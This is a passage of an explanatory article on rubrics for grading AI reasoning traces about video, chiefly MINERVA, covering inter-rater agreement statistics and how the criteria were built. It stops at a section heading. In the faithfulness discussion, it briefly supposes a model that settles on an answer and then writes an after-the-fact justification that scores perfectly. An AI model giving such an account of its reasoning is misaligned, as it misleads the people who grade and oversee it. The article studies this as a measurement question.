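# Rubrics for grading a model's reasoning: temporal, perceptual, logical and completeness criteria, and what rater agreement says about them

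## What is a reasoning rubric, and how is agreement between raters measured?

A reasoning rubric is a list of qualities to look for in an AI model's written reasoning, with a scale and instructions for scoring each one. Researchers use rubrics because many models write out their steps before they answer, and the steps can be wrong even when the answer is right. People may score a sample of the model's outputs, or a second model may score all of them. The scores are of little use unless another rater using the same rubric on the same text would give similar ones, which is why much of the research on rubrics is about agreement between raters.

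The best-known rubric for questions about video comes from MINERVA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that researchers at Google DeepMind and Columbia University released in 2025. It has 1,515 five-option multiple-choice questions about 223 videos. *MINERVA* (Nagrani, Menon and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning on four qualities: temporal (does it refer to the right part of the video?), perceptual (did the model see, hear and read correctly?), logical (do the inferences follow?) and completeness (is every necessary step included?). The paper has two versions that use the same rubric but report different human studies, so their figures are not interchangeable. Raters scored 400 pieces of reasoning from three models in the May 2025 preprint, and 200 from five models in the October 2025 conference version.

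### Right answers from bad reasoning

In one MINERVA video, an electrician holds up a Wago 221 lever nut, a small connector for electrical wires. The question asks for the sum of all the numbers visible on it when it first appears. The person who wrote the reference solution found the connector at 05:12 and read 221 on it, then read eight more numbers off the side as the electrician turned it (24, 12, 0.14, 0.2, 4, 5, 50 and 32). The total was 348.34.

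The model that Nagrani and colleagues tested also chose 348.34, which would earn full marks if only the answer were graded, but it had read none of these numbers. According to its written reasoning, the transcript mentions the connector at 05:13 without listing the digits. The model instead used the digits that "typical" connectors of this kind carry, added 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1 to get 8, and chose 348.34 as the closest option, assuming that "other minor digits" made up the difference.

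With five options, blind guessing succeeds one time in five, so some cases like this will occur. In *VideoVera*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often correct answers come with incorrect steps, using 1,000 video questions about directions, routes and the order of events. They built the questions from existing annotations, such as the positions of objects and the start and end times of actions, so that a program could check every step against known facts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer 47.8% of the time, but gave both the right answer and fully correct steps only 19.1% of the time. One missing or misplaced step fails the whole chain, so a correct answer that fails this test is not necessarily a lucky guess. A score based only on answers gives every correct answer the same credit, whether or not the steps are correct.

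The problem is older than video models. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a study of olympiad-level mathematics in which as many as 51.8% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds that grading only the answer cannot show where the process failed.

Grading the steps can also distinguish between models that answer the same questions correctly. Ma and colleagues trained two copies of one model, rewarding one for correct answers alone and the other for correct steps as well. On the 434 questions that both copies answered correctly, the copy rewarded for answers alone gave fully correct steps for 208, and the other did so for 229.

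### Traces, criteria and graders

A model's *reasoning trace* is the series of steps it writes on the way to its answer. In text problems, these steps are mostly inferences and calculations. For video problems, Nagrani and colleagues also count finding the right moment and perceiving what is there. For example, one of their questions requires the solver to read the moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², off the screen at 02:26, find an equation at 03:16 and multiply by 5.

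A model's written trace may or may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace faithful when it does, and propose testing this by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes. A rubric applies to the steps as written and does not include such a test.

Each quality that a rubric scores separately is a *criterion*, and the set of permitted scores is the *scale*. MINERVA's scale has three points: 0 if the trace does not fulfil the criterion at all, 1 if it partially fulfils it and 2 if it completely fulfils it. Nagrani and colleagues found that both people and models had trouble scoring consistently with more than three points. Other researchers use finer scales and describe each point in words. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has four criteria with five points each. On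 its factuality criterion, for example, minor factual errors in a mostly accurate trace earn a 4, while "some factual errors or unsupported claims" earn a 3. MINERVA's three points have the same general wording for every criterion, which leaves more to the rater's judgement.

A rater could instead give the whole trace one overall mark, which is called *holistic* scoring. Giving a separate mark for each criterion is called *analytic* scoring, and it can distinguish traces that could easily get the same overall mark. For example, another MINERVA question asks how many cars drive past while a man in a navy sweater vest first speaks. The man speaks from 00:05 to 00:48, and 11 cars pass. The model answered 11 but placed the speech at around 07:15, which is a temporal error. In the connector trace, the time is right to within a second but the perception is missing.

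An overall mark can also hide disagreement about individual criteria. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three readers score 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria that add up to 100 points. The reliability of the readers' averaged scores, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.821 for the total but only 0.231 for "natural Korean phrasing" and 0.405 for creativity of content.

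An *automatic grader*, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a language model that receives the rubric in its prompt and scores traces in place of a person. MINERVA's is MiRA, short for MINERVA Reasoning Assessment. Its prompt presents the trace as a student's work and includes the four criteria, several scored examples and an instruction to give four scores. In one example, the "student" correctly counts three passes before a hockey goal but gives no times, and receives 2 each for perception, logic and completeness, and 0 for time.

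That prompt also contains a *reference trace*, a correct chain of reasoning written by a person. The reference traces in MINERVA average 92 words and four timestamps. With a reference, the grader only has to compare two texts, which takes much less work than processing a long video. Without one, it must either use the video or trust the model's account of it. A common concern is that a correct trace may look wrong because it reasons differently from the reference. Nagrani and colleagues reply that video leaves less room for such differences than mathematics or programming, because any sound reasoning must rely on the same moments and visible facts. For the preprint, they ran MiRA both with and without the reference.

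Nwadike and colleagues treat rubric scoring as a fallback for when they can't check arithmetic by machine or replay a model's tool use, and they advise treating rubric scores as weaker evidence. They are surely right where a mechanical check is possible. It was possible in VideoVera because the questions came from structured annotations. It is much harder for a question such as why the gravedigger in a short film pulls a gun on a man in a khaki suit, and MINERVA has many questions like this.

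### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if the rating were repeated. *Validity* is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Two raters who both judged completeness by the length of the trace would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would measure length instead of completeness.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Trained evaluators rated 60 of the interpretations, and an automatic grader scored them too. One speaker had said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model had written that the interviewer was astonished. The evaluators gave this interpretation an average of 4.89 out of 5. The grader gave it 2 for faithfulness, with the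 explanation that it introduced information "not explicitly stated". Han and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere and concluded that the faithfulness score rewarded closeness to the literal wording. A grader could apply that rule with complete consistency and still miss what the evaluators valued.

Nwadike and colleagues call a *trace* valid when its steps are correct and consistent with one another, whereas in measurement, validity is a property of scores. Agreement statistics are evidence about the reliability of scores, but they provide little evidence about validity in the measurement sense.

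### Six measures of agreement

Suppose two raters score six traces on one criterion, using the scale from 0 to 2. Rater A gives 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. Rater B gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. They rank the traces the same way, but B always scores one point lower. The common measures of agreement give very different values for these scores.

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
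| Exact agreement | pₒ = identical pairs / all pairs | Matches that arise by chance | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | The size of a miss | −0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | Whether a gap comes from strictness or from scatter | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, with Dₑ from pooled scores | Which rater gave which score | 0.08 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Vₜ / (Vₜ + Vᵣ + Vₑ) | That the scores may be ranks, with unequal steps between them | 0.38 |
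| Pearson's r | cov(A, B) / (sd(A) × sd(B)) | Any constant difference in level or spread | 1 |

**Exact agreement** is the share of traces on which the two scores are identical, here none out of six. Its weakness is that it also counts matches that happen by chance. Two raters who scored at random, using all three scores equally often, would match on a third of the traces.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. The term pₑ is the share of matches expected if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Half of A's scores are 1s and half are 2s, while half of B's are 0s and half are 1s. They can match only when both give a 1, so pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Kappa is therefore (0 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about −0.33. The negative value means that A and B match less often than expected by chance.

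Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. *Optimizing Reliability of Real-Time Sonographic Examination and Scoring of Joint Synovitis*, a study of ultrasound scores on a scale from 0 to 3, argues that a 0 against a 3 should not count the same as a 2 against a 3. **Weighted kappa** counts larger disagreements more heavily. In the quadratic form, Dₒ is the average squared gap between the paired scores and Dₑ is the average squared gap expected by chance. A and B are always one point apart, so Dₒ is 1. Random pairing of their scores would give squared gaps of 1, 0, 4 and 1 equally often, so Dₑ is 1.5. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33. If disagreements were weighted by the gap itself instead of its square, the observed and expected averages would both be 1 and weighted kappa would be 0. Changing only the weights can therefore change the result for the same scores from below chance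 to above chance.

**Krippendorff's alpha** has the same form, and it can handle any number of raters and missing scores. The difference is in how the gap expected by chance is calculated. Weighted kappa uses each rater's own mix of scores, so B's strictness is already part of the expected gap. Alpha pools all twelve scores (three 0s, six 1s and three 2s) and uses the average squared gap between two scores drawn from the pool. That average is about 1.09, hardly more than the observed gap of 1, so alpha is 0.08.

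The **intraclass correlation**, or ICC, divides the variance of the scores into a part due to real differences between traces (Vₜ), a part due to differences in level between raters (Vᵣ) and a remainder (Vₑ). For A and B, the standard estimates are Vₜ = 0.3, Vᵣ = 0.5 and Vₑ = 0. The ICC for absolute agreement is Vₜ divided by the sum of all three, which is 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. The ICC for consistency leaves Vᵣ out of the formula, which gives A and B a perfect 1. Park and Han report absolute agreement, and Han and colleagues report consistency. If a paper reports only an "ICC", readers can't tell whether a difference in strictness between raters would lower it.

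An ICC can also describe either one rater or the average of several. If R is the value for a single rater, the value for the mean of k raters is kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). In the interview study, the single-rater values were 0.49 to 0.55, and averaging three evaluators raised them to between 0.74 and 0.78. The essay study's 0.231 for natural phrasing is the value for the average of three readers, and the value for one reader is 0.091. The higher value is appropriate for a study that uses panel averages throughout, but it overstates reliability in a study where each trace gets one rater.

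**Pearson's r** measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The first step is to subtract each rater's own average, which is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. This leaves both raters with the same list, three values of −0.5 and three of +0.5, so r is 1. Doubling B's scores would not change r.

### Correlation and agreement

How much A and B agree on the six traces depends on the measure. Exact agreement and plain kappa count only identical scores, and A and B never gave a trace the same score. Quadratic weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. Pearson's r ignores the difference between their average scores, so it measures correlation (whether they order and space the traces alike) rather than agreement (whether they give the same scores).

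Which one to ask for depends on how the scores will be used. If B is an automatic grader, a constant error of one point does no harm when the aim is to rank models, but it does a great deal when the aim is to report how good a model's reasoning is or to reject traces below some mark. MINERVA rescales its scores to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale A's average would be 0.75 and B's 0.25.

Both versions of MINERVA use Pearson's r to compare MiRA with human raters. This is reasonable for ranking traces, but a high r does not show whether MiRA's average scores are right. In psychology, *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, a review of tests of how children understand other people's minds, follows guidelines that recommend weighted kappa for ordered scores and rate both percentage agreement and Pearson's r as less adequate.

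In the interview study, the automatic grader's ranking of the five models moderately matched the human ranking, but its scores were higher. Han and colleagues compared the models' overall scores using Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The correlation was 0.60, although with only five models a value like that can easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). The scores differed by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale. People's averages for the models ranged from 3.48 to 4.05 and the grader's from 4.14 to 4.94, so the grader's lowest average was above the highest human one.

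### Where the verbal labels come from

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word such as "substantial". These words usually come from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, with cut-offs they called arbitrary. *Fostering Responsible Innovation in Health*, a paper on a tool for assessing health innovations, lists the levels: below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistics for diagnostic testing, uses a stricter scale, on which a kappa of 0.70 is only "moderate" and 0.50 is "weak".

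Even if everyone used the same scale, the label would depend on which coefficient was used. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients*, from the proceedings of a 2017 psychometrics meeting, reports 20 coefficients for each of four data sets and finds very different values for the same data. The health-innovation paper applies the Landis and Koch labels to kappa and a separate set to Pearson's r. On those scales, raters A and B show "poor" agreement on plain kappa, "fair" agreement on weighted kappa and a "very high" correlation.

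## How were the four criteria chosen?

Nagrani and colleagues derived the four MINERVA criteria from models' mistakes. They compared models' traces with human-written reference traces, sorted the errors into four kinds and turned each kind into a question for raters. The criteria therefore depend on the questions in the dataset and on the models that answered them.

### The questions and the reference traces

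Human raters, all native English speakers with graduate degrees, wrote MINERVA's questions, answer options and reference traces. The videos come from YouTube and last 12 minutes on average, and the longest lasts 100 minutes. Science and mathematics lectures make up only 8% of the dataset, because in most lectures the speech matters more than the picture. The rest are short films, sports and board games, and lifestyle videos such as cooking and travel.

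The raters' instructions ruled out questions that a person could answer from a few frames, or from common sense and outside knowledge alone. Each question had to require at least two of 13 skills, such as counting, reading or working out a character's goal. The researchers then removed questions that several language models could answer from text alone. Given only the remaining questions and their options, GPT-4o scored 19.6%, no better than guessing, partly because it was one of the models used in the filter. People scored 92.5%, and the best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.2%.

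The instructions for reference traces matter more for the rubric. Nagrani and colleagues told raters to treat a step as an action that helps solve the question, to include only steps a person needs to get the answer, and to leave out irrelevant information. Almost all reference traces (99.6%) contain timestamps. The October 2025 version of the dataset also breaks the questions into 4,065 simpler sub-questions, about 2.7 per question. Each typically covers a single step and lists the earlier sub-questions it depends on.

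### From errors to a rubric

The researchers read outputs from a range of models and found that the errors fell into four general categories. They then rewrote the categories as questions, gave these questions to the human raters, and included them in MiRA's prompt. They do not report how many outputs they read to identify the categories, or whether a second person sorting the same errors would have produced the same groups.

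| Criterion | The error as first defined | The question for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Choosing the wrong part of the video | "were time ranges provided for each piece of information from the video"; if so, are they right? |
| Perceptual | Misidentifying objects, actions or events, or misreading speech or on-screen text | "was the relevant information perceived accurately from the video?" |
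| Logical | Reasoning badly from what the model perceived, including errors of arithmetic | "was the reasoning logically sound, given the information perceived", even if the model perceived it wrongly? |
| Completeness | Leaving out a step that the correct answer requires | "were any steps skipped in the given answer or left unstated?" |

The two right-hand columns do not quite match. A temporal error was originally a wrong choice of moment, but under the rubric a trace can also lose marks for giving no times at all. Completeness originally covered only required steps, but the word "required" is missing from the question, so a rater who follows it literally could mark down a trace for skipping something trivial.

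Nagrani and colleagues illustrate each kind of error with a trace from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In the temporal example, the model had to say what happens in a wrestling video after the announcer names the reward for winning the match. The announcement runs from 02:15 to 02:21, and the crowd then boos loudly. But the model looked at around 03:04 and answered that the wrestlers begin to fight.

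Their example for perception is a question about the significance of a basketball player's last shot. Her team was losing 62–60, so the shot would have tied the game. The model reported a score of 60–60 and concluded that the shot would have given her team the lead. This could just as well be a temporal error, because the model took its score from 1:23 and the shot comes at 1:47. If the screen did show 60–60 at 1:23, the model read the score correctly but at the wrong time.

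In the example for the logical criterion, a man is sitting in a cage and the model is asked his name. Another character runs towards him shouting "Jacob", and the man responds. The model answered "Ryan", because somebody says "Hey, it's Ryan!" a few seconds later. Nagrani and colleagues treat this as bad logic, since the model concluded that the man was called Ryan just because another character used the name. The speaker may well have been giving his own name. But the model's trace includes, as a fact about the video, the statement that the man "is referred to by the name 'Ryan'". If a rater takes that as what the model perceived, the conclusion follows and the mistake is one of perception.

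In the completeness example, the solver has to add up the numbers on the six tiles around two settlements in a board game (5, 8, 10, 9, 11 and 4), which total 47. The model wrote only that the tiles add up to 49. Leaving out the steps is a fault in itself, and it also keeps a rater from telling whether the model misread a tile or added wrongly. The rater therefore has no good basis for either the perceptual or the logical score.

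The researchers chose these examples to show the categories as clearly as possible, but at least two could fit in a different category.

### What the scored examples reward

The four scored examples in MiRA's prompt show how the researchers wanted the criteria applied and where the written definitions are insufficient.

| Trace | Final answer | Perceptual | Temporal | Logical | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
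| A magician's instructions | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Hearts on a building | Wrong | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A woman's reaction to crying | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Passes before a hockey goal | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first trace is a single sentence that correctly answers that the whole audience must close their eyes for a wish to come true. It contains no reasoning and, as expected, scores 0 for completeness. It still gets full marks for logic, presumably because it contains nothing to fault, and for perception, because the answer agrees with the video. A model that guessed the right option and wrote it down would get half the available points.

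The hearts trace is also a single sentence. The building has nine hearts, and the model reports five. The trace gets a logical score of 0, although a miscount looks like a failure of perception and, under the rubric, graders should judge logic independently of whether the perception was correct. There are two possible reasons for the 0, neither of which is in the prompt. Five was not one of the options, or counting could be treated as a kind of calculation, since arithmetic belongs under logic. The second reason conflicts with MINERVA's own list of skills, which defines numerical reasoning as all mathematical operations *other than* counting.

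This trace gets full marks on the temporal criterion because it mentions 00:37, when the picture of the building appears. The question already contained that timestamp, so the model only had to copy it.

In the third trace, a woman in blue cries and the question is how a woman in green reacts. According to the reference trace, she looks at a man and widens her eyes, which shows that she is worried. The model described her leaning forward and placing a comforting hand on the other woman's shoulder, and concluded that she was showing empathy. That conclusion would be sound if the gesture had happened, so the definition points to a logical score of 2, but the trace received 1 in the example. It also received 0 for completeness despite having several steps, apparently because they are not the steps in the reference, so one mistaken perception lowered three scores.

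The hockey trace has the opposite problem. Its total of three passes is correct, but it doesn't follow from the steps, which describe only two passes and then a shot. In the reference trace, the solver discovers from a replay that the apparent shot was a third pass, which another player deflected into the goal. The model's trace includes neither the replay nor this discovery, yet it scores 2 for logic and 2 for completeness in the example.

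Across the four examples, both traces with right answers get 2 for logic, and both with wrong answers get less. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the grader has to learn from them, and none shows good logic leading to a wrong answer or bad logic losing marks despite a right one. A separate logical criterion would be most useful in those cases. The written instructions for human raters have the same four questions and scale but no scored examples, so people and the automatic grader may have applied different standards.

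### Two questions on a three-point scale

The temporal criterion covers both whether the trace gives times for its claims and whether those times are right. A trace with no times gets 0. A trace that gives a wrong time for every claim might get 0 because none is accurate, or 1 because it does give times. A score of 1 could also mean that half the claims have accurate times and the rest have none, or that one time out of six is wrong.

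A low average score on this criterion could mean that the model finds the right moment but doesn't mention it, or that it looks in the wrong place. The first problem needs a different prompt, and the second needs better perception or better search.

Nagrani and colleagues reduced this problem by including the four rubric questions in the prompt, so the models knew that time ranges would count. They chose this prompt because it worked best of the three they tried on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and then used it for the other models too. Gemini's accuracy rose from 46.5% when it answered directly to 51.2% when it reasoned first and 53.5% when it also had the rubric. Because the criteria also served as instructions, part of the temporal score reflects how well a model follows an instruction about format.

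The researchers rejected finer scales as too hard to use consistently, but they give no figures for those scales. On a three-point scale, the middle score has to cover everything between complete success and complete failure, which is a wide range when one criterion contains two questions. They could instead have split the temporal criterion in two and kept the three points.

### Other ways of dividing up reasoning

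Most research on grading traces deals with text. Lee and Hockenmaier reviewed it and sorted the many criteria in use into four categories. *Groundedness* is whether a step is true to the query, meaning the question and any documents supplied with it. *Validity* is whether the step is free of errors, such as a bad inference or a wrong calculation. *Coherence* is whether the earlier steps supply what the step needs. For example, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. *Utility* is whether the step helps to reach the correct answer.

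Suppose a trace includes the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The claim is ungrounded if a document in the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps in the trace give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76. A step can fail in both ways, and Lee and Hockenmaier do not treat their categories as mutually exclusive.

If the video counts as part of the query, MINERVA's perceptual criterion is a form of groundedness. So is the accuracy half of the temporal criterion, because a timestamp is a claim about the video. The logical criterion corresponds to validity. Completeness is closest to coherence, but it concerns missing steps rather than the steps present, so a trace that stops halfway can be coherent and still incomplete.

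Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence more subjective than the other three, because people disagree about which steps are too obvious to state. They cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one team of annotators marked as a necessary step and another as unnecessary. MINERVA's completeness criterion has the same difficulty. A reference trace only partly removes it, because its writer also had to decide what was too obvious to mention.

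Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a different scheme in *MM-THEBench*, a benchmark of 1,340 questions about images and videos, 119 of them about videos. They began with knowledge, perception and reasoning, three capabilities they believe a model needs. The three differ in where a step gets its information. A knowledge step uses something the model learned in training, a perception step uses the text, image or video in front of it, and a reasoning step uses earlier results. A step can have more than one label. For example, recognising the Eiffel Tower in a photograph takes both perception and knowledge.

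Huang and colleagues divide the three capabilities into 17 subcategories, which settle some cases that MINERVA leaves open. They class counting objects as perception and arithmetic as reasoning, so the hearts trace would contain only a perception error. They treat finding the right moment in a video as one of seven kinds of perception, without a criterion of its own.

MM-THEBench also differs from MINERVA in its scoring. MINERVA uses the same four questions for every trace, while MM-THEBench has a separate checklist for each problem, with an average of 6.25 yes-or-no items and more points for the harder ones. One item is whether the model correctly counts the capybaras on an adult's left. A grader needs less judgement to answer that than to decide whether perception was "partially" correct. But someone has to write and check a new list for each problem. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5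 Pro to draft the reasoning steps and the lists. People reviewed all the steps, which took about 120 hours, and audited a tenth of the lists.

| MINERVA | Lee and Hockenmaier | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal: are the times right? | Groundedness | Perception |
| Temporal: are there times at all? | None | None |
| Perceptual | Groundedness | Perception |
| Logical | Validity | Reasoning |
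| Completeness | Coherence, in part | Share of the necessary steps that appear in the trace |
| None | Utility | Share of the trace's steps that are correct and relevant |
| None | None | Knowledge |

### What the four criteria leave out

MINERVA's rubric has no criterion for relevance or redundancy. The people who wrote the reference traces had instructions to leave out irrelevant information, but the rubric does not require models to do so. A model's trace could describe every scene in the video, including the few that matter, without losing points for the irrelevant ones.

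This omission probably matters a lot for models that write out long deliberations. In MM-THEBench, Qwen3-VL-235B covered 58% of the necessary steps in image questions, but only 23% of its own steps matched a necessary one. Huang and colleagues attribute the low match rate largely to redundant or irrelevant steps. A completeness criterion with no penalty for such steps encourages these models to write even more.

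The rubric also has no criterion for knowledge. Errors of pure knowledge do occur in MINERVA, though they should be rare because its raters avoided questions that outside knowledge alone could answer. The model that guessed the digits on the electrical connector was relying on its memory of typical connectors, but this counts only as a perceptual error under the rubric. The omission would matter much more for other kinds of video. *Act2See* (2026) describes Social Genome, a benchmark of 272 videos of social interactions, in which 51% of the steps in the human-written traces rely on knowledge from outside the video.

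None of the four criteria covers faithfulness, meaning whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. In the connector example, the model openly described a guess, so its trace may have been faithful even though it deserves low scores. Another model could settle on an answer first, then write a careful, accurate justification with all the right timestamps, and get full marks. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong.

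The rubric also gives little guidance on errors that cause other errors. In the wrestling example, the model looked at the wrong moment and so missed the booing. Its description of the fight may have been accurate for the moment it looked at. A rater has to decide whether to take marks off for time only, or for perception as well. When grading logic, raters are supposed to accept whatever the model perceived, but the rubric has no such rule for the other criteria.

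Singh, Nagrani and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in grading errors in *MINERVA-Cultural*. Penalising every later error counts the first one several times, but stopping at the first error gives no information about the rest. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions in 18 regional settings, and they use its reference traces to draw a graph of the evidence each answer needs, with arrows from each piece to those that depend on it. They find the model's first error, give it a corrective hint and let it try again, repeating this until it solves the problem, so that each step is tested separately. With this method, they attributed 75% of failures to the visual perception of cultural elements. The method requires rerunning the model, so it cannot grade existing traces.

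A trace may score well on one of the four criteria despite having flaws that the criterion is meant to catch. *Minerva-Ego* (Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues, 2026) applied the rubric to 1,160 questions about kitchen videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. An automatic grader gave all four models good scores for completeness, but their traces included only 20–50% of the relevant objects in the reference traces. Some of the missing objects may not have been essential. But many of the questions depend on which objects a person handles, so the completeness scores seem too high for traces that omit at least half of them.

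### Criteria from errors and criteria from theory

Because the four criteria came from observed errors, each one describes a mistake that models make. Looking at the wrong part of a long video is a common and serious mistake, so a rubric for video needs to record it, but few people starting from a general theory of reasoning would have made timestamps a quarter of the score. *Active Video Perception* (2025) uses the four criteria to evaluate a system that searches a video in several rounds, and *VLX-VR* (2026) uses the reference traces as its standard for what evidence a model should have found. Adoption by other researchers makes results easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that the four categories were the right ones.

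The main risk is that the list is too narrow, because the researchers could find only errors that these models made on these questions, and only those that show up when one compares a trace with a reference. That comparison does not reveal whether a trace is faithful, and the choice of questions largely excluded errors of knowledge. Models have also changed. Lee and Hockenmaier note that newer ones write long traces in which they hesitate, backtrack and correct themselves, and that existing measures do not handle this well. The MINERVA rubric does not specify whether a model should lose marks for first reading the basketball score as 60–60 if it then checks again and gets 62–60.

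Nwadike and colleagues chose their criteria on theoretical grounds. They define reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, and which ends when the result meets some condition. In their notation, a problem *x* leads to a first state s₁ = f₁(x), each later state is sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁), and the search stops at the first state for which H(x, sₜ) = 1. On this basis they propose two criteria for traces, faithfulness and the validity of the steps.

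A definition like this can reveal gaps in a rubric that a list of errors would not. If reasoning includes knowing when to stop, then a model can fail by stopping too early or by continuing too long. MINERVA's completeness criterion covers stopping too early, but nothing in the rubric covers continuing too long.

But a rubric based on theory can miss what is specific to a task. For example, defining reasoning as search gives no reason to check whether a trace includes time ranges. Theory can also produce categories that matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Knowledge is one of the three main dimensions of MM-THEBench, but Huang and colleagues found that traces with only knowledge errors were relatively rare, while perception and reasoning errors often occurred together. Their benchmark contains few videos and draws on eight existing datasets, so the proportions might differ on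 other data.

The contrast is not absolute, because people rarely sort errors without some idea of what they will find. In their introduction, Nagrani and colleagues explain that answering a question about a video often requires finding the right moment, recognising what is there and using logic to connect the pieces. Three of their four error categories match that description. The errors may simply have confirmed it, but researchers who expected different categories could have sorted the same traces differently, as the basketball and "Ryan" examples suggest.

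## Where do human raters disagree on these criteria?

Nagrani and colleagues had people score traces with the MINERVA rubric for both versions of their paper, but neither version gives a measure of how far the raters agreed or the number who scored each trace. The researchers could have calculated agreement only if traces had more than one rater, and the paper includes only the results for the raters as a group.

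The supplement mentions a second rater who checked 10% of the data "to gauge interrater agreement for the human study". In that study, people watched the videos and answered the multiple-choice questions; it did not involve the rubric. A senior reviewer also checked the questions and reference traces and made any final changes. This probably removed some mistakes, but the reviewer saw a colleague's answers before correcting them, so their judgments were not independent.

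The best evidence on human disagreement therefore comes from other studies, in which two or more people marked times in videos, located people and objects, or graded written reasoning. These tasks resemble parts of what MINERVA's raters did, but none of the studies used the MINERVA rubric.

### What the perceptual scores measure

On the perceptual criterion, MINERVA's raters judged whether the model perceived the relevant information accurately "from the video". They had the video, the correct answer and the reference trace. Nagrani and colleagues note that having the answer and reference trace made rating much quicker, because raters did not need to watch a long video for each output. If a rater skipped the video, the perceptual score measures how well the model's trace matches what another person reported seeing.

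This works well when the reference trace contains the relevant detail. In the connector example, the trace lists all nine numbers, so a rater can see that the model read none of them. It works less well when the trace leaves the detail out. In the example of the woman in green, the model said she put a comforting hand on another woman's shoulder. The reference trace mentions that she asked the other woman about video games, looked at a man and widened her eyes, but not that she made this gesture. A rater who relies on the text has to decide whether the gesture didn't happen or the writer thought it wasn't worth including, while a rater who opens the video can check.

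Sharing a reference trace probably makes raters agree more, because they all compare the model's claims with the same text. But if the trace's writer misread a number in the video, raters who trusted the trace would all mark the correct reading as wrong. High agreement on MINERVA's perceptual scores therefore would not show that the scores were right about the video.

### Marking times

People agree closely on when an action starts and ends if they already know which action to mark. For *Know-Show* (Sugandhika, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can locate the evidence for their answers, two trained annotators independently re-marked a subset of each other's samples. Their start times differed by 0.4 on average and their end times by 0.7. The paper gives no unit, but its other timing results are in seconds. Most of the videos show people at home, and the average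 action in those videos lasts 12 seconds, so differences of this size hardly matter.

However, the two annotators worked from the same guidelines, and their times sometimes differed much more from those of people outside the team than from each other's. The home videos came with start and end times from an older dataset, Charades, in which closing a door could last 10 to 25 seconds. Sugandhika and colleagues thought this typically takes less than five seconds, and their annotators corrected such cases. The earlier annotators may have been careless, or they may have included the walk to the door.

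The task in *RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is harder because the questions describe the target only indirectly, as in "Which segment causes the glass to break?", so a person has to work out which event to mark. For 200 of the questions, two annotators independently watched the whole video and marked a start and an end. The researchers measured overlap as the time both intervals cover divided by the time at least one of them covers, which is 1 for identical intervals and 0 for intervals that share no time.

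The average overlap between the two annotators was 0.737. The researchers also report the share of cases with an overlap of at least 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and subtracting one share from another gives the share of cases between those two thresholds.

| Overlap | Between the two annotators | Between annotators and the benchmark's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 60.0% | 55.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 17.5% | 18.5% |
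| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Below 0.3 | 20.0% | 21.5% |

Few cases have an intermediate overlap. Even if every other case were at the top of its band, the 120 cases in the top row would need an average overlap of at least 0.90 for the overall average to reach 0.737. So in most cases the annotators marked almost the same interval. In a fifth of cases they marked largely different intervals, either because they chose different events or because one person marked only a small part of what the other did.

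Feng and colleagues conclude that people can solve the questions and that the answers are stable over time. The first conclusion seems fair, but the second is too generous for the 40 cases with little overlap. A reviewer had already judged that each question had exactly one correct segment. Some of the 40 may be annotator mistakes, but others are probably questions where the reviewer missed a second reasonable answer.

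MINERVA's raters had an easier job than either pair of annotators because the reference trace already contained the relevant times. Any doubt about which moment counts would have come up earlier, when someone wrote the trace. For example, one MINERVA question asks how long a woman would take to knead some dough if she worked twice as fast. In the reference trace, she starts mixing with a spoon at 01:11, starts kneading by hand at 01:21 and finishes at 02:40. The writer counted from 01:11, which gives 89 seconds, and chose 45 seconds as the answer. Counting from 01:21 gives 79 seconds, and half of that is still closer to 45 than to any other option. A model that counted from 01:21 would arguably have reasoned better, but a rater who checked its times strictly against the reference could mark it down.

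### Perception and logic

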